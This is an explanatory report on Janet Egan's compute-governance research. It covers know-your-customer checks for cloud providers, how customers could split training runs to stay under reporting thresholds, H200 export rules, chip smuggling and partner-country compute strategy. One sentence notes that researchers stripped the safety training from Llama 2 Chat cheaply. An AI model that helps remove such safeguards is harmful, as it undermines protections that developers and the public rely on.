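# Janet Egan's work on compute governance and national security AI policy

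## Why governments can use computing power to govern AI

Janet Egan studies AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, lists her as senior fellow and deputy director of the think tank's Technology and National Security Program. She was previously a director in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Her government work covered 5G security, foreign investment and critical infrastructure, and according to CNAS she was the first director of policy in Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience. She has a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, and three papers about computing power that she co-wrote in 2023 and 2024 also list the school as her affiliation. Open Philanthropy funded the first of her two main CNAS reports, published in July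 2025, and Founders Pledge funded the second, published in November 2025. Egan also mentors fellows in MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, security and governance.

Egan's central argument is that control over computing power gives the United States its best means of influencing advanced AI. Researchers call this resource compute, a term that covers both the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation these supply. Developers measure the size of a training run, in which a model learns from data, by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

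### What sets compute apart

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, are very hard to contain. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips, by contrast, are like ordinary goods. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, no one else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

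Sastry and colleagues name four properties that compute has because it is physical. Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, meaning that people can be prevented from using it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

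This argument depends on compute being closely tied to what a model can do. The authors note that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and that performance improved fairly predictably with it. Most product regulation deals with use, but they give two reasons for regulators to look at training as well. First, a single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively few chips, so a stolen or freely shared model can spread undetected. Second, some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, require very little use of the model.

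According to the paper, a government that can see and control compute can do three things. It can see who is building advanced systems, for instance through reports from cloud companies or a registry of chips. It can steer development, for instance by giving health or climate researchers access to public computers. And it can enforce rules, most simply by having a cloud company refuse service. The paper also describes chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, and training runs that need several parties' consent, like the locks on nuclear weapons. The authors call these technical enforcement ideas highly speculative, and they disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable. Egan is fourteenth of the 19 authors, who are listed roughly by size of contribution. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so it is better evidence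 of the framework Egan works in than of her position on any one mechanism.

The same authors also describe the dangers. Monitoring computation can expose private or commercially sensitive information, and a regulator that collects such data becomes a target for spies. Central control over a vital resource invites abuse and capture by powerful companies. Compute governance also cannot prevent harms that take little computing power. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one chip and $200. The authors therefore want controls to leave small-scale computing alone, to apply only where harm is too grave to deal with afterwards, and to be reviewed at least once a year. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced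 in 2022, so rules within these limits would leave most computing untouched.

### Checking who rents the chips

Most AI developers rent their chips, and here Egan's own contribution begins. US export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022. They did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to deal with this through the companies that run data centres and rent out their computing power, which they call compute providers. They advised against a complete ban on Chinese access, because it would cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. A seller cannot take back an exported chip, they argued, whereas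 a provider can limit or end a rental at any moment. (The same reasoning explains why customer checks fail for chips already inside China, where no American provider stands between the chip and its user.)

Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige banks to verify who their clients are and to report suspicious ones. A compute provider would do the same for any customer whose total use of compute reaches a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, so that the checks would apply to developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert easily into FLOP. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without having passed the checks,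 the provider would cut off access.

To check a customer, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, a tax number, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would compare these details with government registers, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would then monitor for use that does not fit the stated purpose and keep records of the customers it served or refused.

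Only some customers would go on to a report to the government, namely those who match a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions
- owners, directors or internet addresses with strong links to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
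- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service, fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties, and use export controls to stop service to military or intelligence users. Egan and Heim also wanted to require a licence to supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, and to create a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. They used the history of banking to argue that real penalties were needed. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports.

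The example of banking also raises an objection about cost. Egan and Heim cite a figure of $40.7 billion for what financial institutions in the United States spent on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They answer that the threshold would affect only a handful of very large customers and the few providers able to serve them. That was reasonable in 2023, but they also expected training runs to double in size every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year.

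### What a provider can see

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data, and a scheme that broke this promise would lose the industry's support. Egan and Heim argued that billing information is enough to begin with. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), including Egan as a primary author, tested this claim in more detail in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small companies. The table below summarizes their findings.

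| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, with some loss of performance |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, with some loss of performance |
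| Contents of the job | Code, training data | No | Providers normally cannot look |

From the middle rows, a provider can work out how much compute a customer has used and for what kind of work, without reading anything private. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside, while serving a model to the public produces constant traffic with the internet. Software that uses such measurements has distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy.

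Heim and colleagues doubt that the 95 percent accuracy would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even 95 percent may be too low. If one large job in a hundred is a frontier training run, and the software errs equally often on both kinds of job, it would raise about five false alarms for every true one. Heim and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer questions, and suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

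A provider cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The authors hope that "confidential computing", in which the chip certifies a fact about a job and reveals nothing else, will one day let providers check these things, but nobody had yet proved it in commercial use. A harder problem is that many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that owns them. Google trains on its own machines, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the developers they serve. In these cases the provider has a strong incentive to help its customer hide a violation, so the paper relies instead on whistleblowers, outside inspection and perhaps limits on such partnerships.

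### How a customer could get under the threshold

An illustrative calculation shows what a threshold catches. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government. Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an H100. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

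A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take some 32,000 chips for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed, which implies only 2.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip. At 34 percent of the peak speed that Sastry and colleagues use for the H100, the run would need about 38,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues say such a run would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of GPT-4's training. The same prices give roughly $500 million for 10^26 FLOP. On any of these estimates, very few customers could place the order with one provider unnoticed.

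It becomes much easier with three providers. If the customer divides the job equally, each provider supplies about 10,700 chips and counts 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a third of the threshold and too little to trigger even the 50 percent warning. The customer could also use the providers in turn, renting all 32,000 chips from one company for a month and then moving the partly trained model to the next. Bank customers similarly broke up deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, which is known as structuring.

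Egan and Heim anticipated that customers might divide their computing among several providers. They wanted providers to share information about customers, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law, and with cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two companies have in common. Heim and colleagues added that providers should record the speed of use as well as the total. This would expose a customer who moves from one company to the next, because 32,000 chips in one place are clearly enough to reach the threshold within three months. It would be less effective against a customer who uses three companies at once, since each supplies only a third of the speed. That customer would still face an engineering problem, because chips in a training run must exchange data constantly and fast, and distance slows them down. Sastry and colleagues warned that better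 methods could weaken this obstacle.

Heim and colleagues also argue that structuring is impractical because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. This is right for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a developer could hide a run only slightly over the threshold by splitting it between two providers.

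More efficient training lets developers stay below a fixed threshold without any deceit. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, the run in the example shrinks to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 8,000 chips for 90 days, and no check applies. Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading developers will spend the savings on still larger runs, so a threshold will continue to catch them. That is a good answer if the danger comes from the most capable models, but not if it begins at a fixed level of ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, because more developers will reach that level as the compute required falls. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews that could lower the threshold as training improves, or raise it as society learns to cope. But each reduction covers more customers and weakens their case that the scheme would be cheap.

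The count can also flag customers whose models were trained with less compute than the threshold. Egan and Heim note that experiments and false starts may bring a developer's total compute to two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer whose final run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Customers could also leave for countries with looser rules. To address this, both papers on compute providers propose international agreement modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. If persuasion failed, the United States could withhold chips from countries that refused to agree. Egan later took up a similar idea, security conditions on foreign data centres.

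### The law in late 2026

Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea by directing the Commerce Department to make American providers identify foreign customers and report those who train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. In early 2024 the department proposed rules that went further, requiring identity checks on all foreign customers, however small. The rules left out American customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and proposed rules are not binding until the department finalizes them.

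Export law did not fill the gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. As a result, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign user trains a model on American chips remotely.

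The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend export controls to remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

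A second bill is closer to Egan and Heim's subject but much weaker than their proposal. The news agency IANS reported in June 2026 that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). The bill's voluntary approach suggests that providers still had no general duty to report suspected misuse at that time.

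Without waiting for either bill to settle the matter, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. Such a rule can take effect before the agency has weighed public comments. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, describes a limit on remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips and servers, issued after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to that affair. If the rule rests on powers BIS already had, providers may challenge it by citing the senators' statement that those powers do not cover remote access.

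A limit by country also differs from the threshold Egan and Heim proposed, which would not have affected smaller customers. It is closer to the ban they advised against. It still depends on the kind of check they proposed, because a company registered in a permitted country can rent chips for an owner in a forbidden one, and a provider will not find out unless it asks who owns the company.

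## Selling AI chips to China

The United States tries to control the sale of AI chips to China because a seller cannot recall a chip once it arrives. The first controls in October 2022 covered the most powerful AI chips, and Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese buyers. A year later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the department also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

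The Trump administration later stopped refusing sales and began charging for them. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weak chip designed for China, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip from Hopper, the generation before Nvidia's current Blackwell line. On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule allowing it to license such sales case by case. The next day Trump set a 25 percent tariff on the H200 and on the MI325X, a comparable chip from AMD.

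Egan and James Sanders, a research associate at CNAS, analysed both measures that week in the think tank's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). They argue that the rule lets China buy a very large amount of compute and that its safeguards are almost entirely unenforceable.

### How much the cap allows

The rule limits exports of each chip model to half the number that customers have bought for use in the United States. Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers:

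2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of 97,000 H200s, or 97,000 H200-equivalents. The same steps add about 41,000 H200-equivalents to the total, so China could buy roughly 890,000.

Both main inputs are estimates rather than sales records. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. Egan and Sanders judge that two million of these were H200s, since that model came into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024. They infer the American share from the location of the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025. The resulting H200 cap is proportional to both inputs, so if Nvidia had sold only 1.5 million H200s, the cap would be about 640,000.

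Egan and Sanders compare the 890,000 with expected Chinese production of 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, the average of two very different forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, to limit China to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of the newer 910D, which Egan and Sanders treat as equal in speed to Nvidia's H100 and so to the H200. Their average implies that they count a 910C as about 0.76 of an H200, which agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) rating of the H200 as about 30 percent more powerful. The table below applies this conversion to each forecast.

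| Forecast of Chinese production in 2026 | H200-equivalents | 890,000 exports as a multiple | 2.3 million exports as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | about 227,000 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Average used by Egan and Sanders | 390,000 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Bloomberg | about 553,000 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The last column shows their high scenario, in which the administration also licenses H100s and the other AMD chips eligible under the rule. They expected the administration to approve only the two chips that bring in tariff revenue.

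Permitted exports exceed Chinese production in every row, so the main finding holds under every forecast. But the comparison is between an allowance that China can use only once and a single year of production. American purchases of the H200 have levelled off, so the cap will hardly grow, while Chinese factories will keep producing chips in 2027.

According to Egan and Sanders, this much compute could train models that match or exceed the American frontier models of the time. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 890,000 chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or 28 times the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. A developer would have to connect them all and supply about 1.1 gigawatts of power, excluding cooling. The United States would still be far ahead. Carnegie expected American firms to produce at least fifty times as much computing power as Chinese firms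 in 2026. If China produced 390,000 H200-equivalents and also bought the full 890,000, the American advantage in new chips would fall to about fifteen to one.

### What reached China

For most of 2026, the Chinese government limited deliveries far more than the American cap did. Egan and Sanders report that in January Chinese customs told agents that Nvidia H200 chips could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". By May, the United States had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But every purchase also needed approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In mid-July, a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the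 summer.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, pending permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia and its partners sent the chips there under the new licences, they had already used about 70 percent of the estimated H200 cap, although few of the chips were in use.

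Nvidia's accounts give a firmer figure. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the 890,000. Kress added that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

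### The safeguards in the January rule

Exporters must certify that no prohibited user, such as a military-linked company, will have access to the chips. Egan and Sanders reply that a Chinese buyer can easily pass chips on once they are inside the country. They cite Huawei, which they say probably obtained nearly three million chips from TSMC through a company called Sophgo. They also cite research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several of the Chinese military's AI contracts were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A list of military companies will therefore miss many of the military's suppliers, although the finding does not show that these firms used American chips for this work. In January 2026 Egan told the broadcaster TaiwanPlus that preventing military use was "virtually impossible",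 according to CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026).

A second condition requires the exporter to describe how its customer screens the people who rent the chips, and to list remote users from countries of concern. In practice, a company such as Alibaba would have to check its own clients on behalf of the US government. Egan and Sanders call this unrealistic, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and the security services. The US government also cannot fine a cloud company in China the way it could fine an American provider under Egan and Heim's scheme.

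Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The test can confirm that a chip is the model named in the licence, but not who will use it. Egan and Sanders suggest that the test may also serve a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200 is made in Taiwan, so the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

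The tariff raises money but does little to limit demand. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A 25 percent charge is unlikely to deter buyers who already face such prices.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. Egan and Sanders doubt that anyone can honestly promise this. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as the Blackwell chips that American customers want, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. The memory maker SK Hynix had sold all its HBM through 2026. Their concern gained support in August, when Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built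 largely for Chinese customers. These unused chips had taken up scarce memory and packaging, though this does not prove that any particular American order was late.

Egan and Sanders suggest that BIS could require location verification, technology that lets a seller or regulator check roughly where a chip is. One method is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

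Location checks could expose a chip moved from a data centre in Malaysia to one in northern China. They cannot stop remote use, because people can use a chip over the internet without moving it. A chip at Alibaba's registered address would pass every check even if a military laboratory were using it from another city.

### Smuggling and the Nvidia investigation

China also gets AI chips through smuggling. Egan's July 2025 report put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, while Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter to October 2026 imply about 80,000. The report put BIS's enforcement budget at $57 million. A 25 percent charge on that quarter's licensed sales would raise about $600 million, more than ten times that budget.

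Nvidia long denied that smuggling was taking place. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had resigned in the second week of November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026).

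The hearing centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran data centres with Nvidia chips. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and US officials allege that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of the investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia placed Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. President Trump has said the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

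McGuire's account for CFR, which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, explains how Megaspeed could buy chips without a licence. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company that Alice Huang owned. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but then received billions of dollars in financing and a large commitment from Alibaba. Reports suggest that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it after June 2025. Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed received, and investigators have not yet established how many reached China or whether Nvidia knew.

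The warning signs in this account closely match those that Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to look for in 2023: hidden owners, money from an unclear source and an order far beyond the customer's apparent means. They designed their checks to screen customers who rent chips, but a seller could use them on buyers too.

The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with part of this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to a business whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about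 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 32,000 chips in the previous section's example of a frontier training run.

BIS attached the duty to the export of the chips, over which it has clear authority, and so avoided the question of whether renting out compute is itself an export. The rule is less legally secure where it applies to earlier arrangements. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about those arrangements contestable. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

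McGuire identifies a gap inside the United States, where a Chinese company's American affiliate can still buy AI chips without a licence. McGuire expected Congress to pass several measures by the end of 2026, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months. Egan and Sanders had warned in January that chipmakers would use the H200 decision to seek permission to sell more advanced chips, and that exporting Blackwell chips on the same terms would greatly increase China's AI capacity.

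### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales also serve American security. Huang and David Sacks, President Trump's former special adviser on AI, say that Chinese companies that build on American chips will come to depend on American software, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and money. In April 2026 Huang said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

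In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan warns against "the illusion that selling chips can trap China inside the American tech ecosystem". Egan and Sanders add that Beijing's vague restrictions keep demand for Huawei's chips growing and let Beijing cut off imports of American chips once it no longer needs them.

The events of 2026 mostly support Egan. The United States offered the chips, and the Chinese government kept most of them out. Officials reportedly allowed companies limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. A government that can ration imports can also limit its companies' dependence on them. But the companies still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special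 permission. Huang can fairly cite these orders as evidence that developers are reluctant to leave Nvidia's software.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to China, partly because it would encourage Chinese suppliers. A ban on sales carries the same risk, although a sale, unlike a rental, is irreversible. Wessner's broader criticism, in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), is that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

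How long China needs American chips depends largely on chipmaking equipment. According to Carnegie, Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. In late 2025, Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the type that prints the finest patterns on chips. Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Egan responded with *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, which argues that a gap in the controls on chipmaking equipment is helping Chinese factories. The problem remained in October 2026. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) wrote that China's newest immersion lithography tools, which are of an older type, were not yet ready for production, but that American and allied companies were speeding their progress by servicing equipment in China. The MATCH Act, another bill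 that McGuire expected to pass, would ban the export of all ASML's immersion machines to China.

The H200 estimate also depends on China's shortage of HBM. Egan and Sanders note that Chinese production could be much higher than 390,000 if the country overcomes that shortage. American chips would then add proportionately less to China's supply, and a ban on selling them would achieve less.

### Has the gap in capability widened?

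Egan and Sanders expected the American lead in compute to grow if US capacity kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed. Egan's July 2025 report had also made a conditional forecast that the gap in capability between American and Chinese models would widen.

By late 2026 the gap was small on general benchmarks. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best model whose weights, the learned numbers that make it up, anyone could download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found a lag about twice as long in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

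Neither figure looks like a large and growing lead, but they do not refute the forecast. Testing it would require knowing the gap in mid-2025 on the same measure. Both figures also compare downloadable models with closed ones, and leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

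The condition was not fully met either, because Chinese developers also had smuggled and rented chips. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Supporters of controls can therefore blame a narrow gap on poor enforcement, while critics can say that controls that let this much through will never produce a wide one. To decide between these views, investigators would need to know how much compute Chinese developers had, including how many chips passed through Megaspeed.

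## Supplying computing power to partner countries

If export controls apply only to China, a Chinese company can still get computing power by smuggling chips in through a third country or by using a data centre there over the internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to prevent both with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted many buyers according to where they were based.

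### The AI Diffusion Framework

The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The closest US allies, including Japan and much of NATO, could buy chips with almost no restriction.
- Companies in most other countries could buy limited numbers without a licence, and more if they met security standards and gave up Chinese technology.
- China, Russia and countries under a US arms embargo could buy none.

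American companies could build data centres abroad if they met the security standards and kept most of their AI compute in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, though only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Two days after the rule's release, Egan and Heim discussed it on a podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Egan was most struck by the rule's openness. Governments usually make national security decisions "in a black box", but this rule told companies in advance what they had to do to get chips. Egan had some sympathy with critics who said it would damage trust in American technology, but she doubted that other countries would pay to build their own supply chain for AI chips. She noted that governments had complained for eight or nine years about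 depending on China for critical minerals and had barely reduced that dependence.

Countries in the middle tier protested. Poland's deputy prime minister called the rule "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would complain to Washington. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) also quotes the American cloud company Oracle, which said the rule would mainly help Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Huawei.

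In April 2025 Egan and her CNAS colleague Spencer Michaels advised the Trump administration on how to revise the rule. In *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*, they endorsed its security aims and called for more effort to promote American AI abroad. They wanted small orders to go through easily, but recommended "cap-like restrictions" on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which they thought could overtake the United States. If the administration dropped the limits on model weights, they wanted it to make customer checks a condition of licences for frontier amounts of compute.

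In May, the administration rescinded the whole Framework and announced large AI deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two countries that Egan and Michaels had wanted to cap.

### The argument for exporting compute

Egan's July 2025 report offers a strategy to replace the Framework. It starts from the claim that compute drives progress at every stage of AI. Developers use it to train models, run experiments that improve the next generation, and let finished models reason longer before they answer. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so followers need less compute to catch up. But the leading developers keep training with more compute, and Egan concludes that whoever has the most compute will stay ahead.

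Egan then argues that data centres create long-term dependence. A customer can replace one AI model with another fairly easily, but a data centre requires huge investment in buildings, chips and power. She cites Huawei as a warning, since it still supplies 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment despite a long American campaign against it. The British company BT estimated that removing Huawei's equipment would cost about $646 million over five years.

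Egan argues that the main supplier of computing power can shape the rules by deciding who may use its data centres, for what purposes and with what security. She compares this with American influence over international finance. In 2012 the United States used that influence to get Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks.

Egan concludes from these steps that the United States should keep frontier training at home and with its closest allies, and sell subfrontier compute (less than the most advanced models need) to partners around the world. If the United States does not supply these partners, she expects China to do so once it can make enough chips.

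The claim about dependence is the most open to dispute. Egan also argues that selling chips to China will not tie it to American technology. The two positions are compatible, because China has its own chip industry and a government that rations imports, while most partners have neither. But data centres replace their chips every few years, so a buyer has regular chances to change supplier even after paying for an expensive building. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) recommends that export policy begin with cloud services and models, the layers above the hardware. The SWIFT example is also awkward for Egan, because countries that saw Iran lose its banking links have good reason to avoid a similar dependence in AI.

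### Six partners

Egan picks two partner countries from each of three groups: undemocratic states with the money and energy to rival American computing power, emerging economies that China might draw closer to itself, and allies trusted enough to share frontier AI development.

| Country | Reason for choosing it | Plans in mid-2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Potential rival in compute | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Continuing ties with China |
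| Saudi Arabia | Potential rival in compute | 6.6-gigawatt facility by 2034 | Huawei is its main 5G supplier |
| India | Emerging economy | 3-gigawatt data centre | Close ties with Russia, including smuggled chips |
| Brazil | Emerging economy | 4.75-gigawatt cluster, starting at 54 megawatts | Chinese companies may rent space there |
| Australia | Close ally | Egan proposes a remote, secure site | Steady power supply |
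| United Kingdom | Close ally | Zones with faster planning and grid connections | High energy costs and local opposition |

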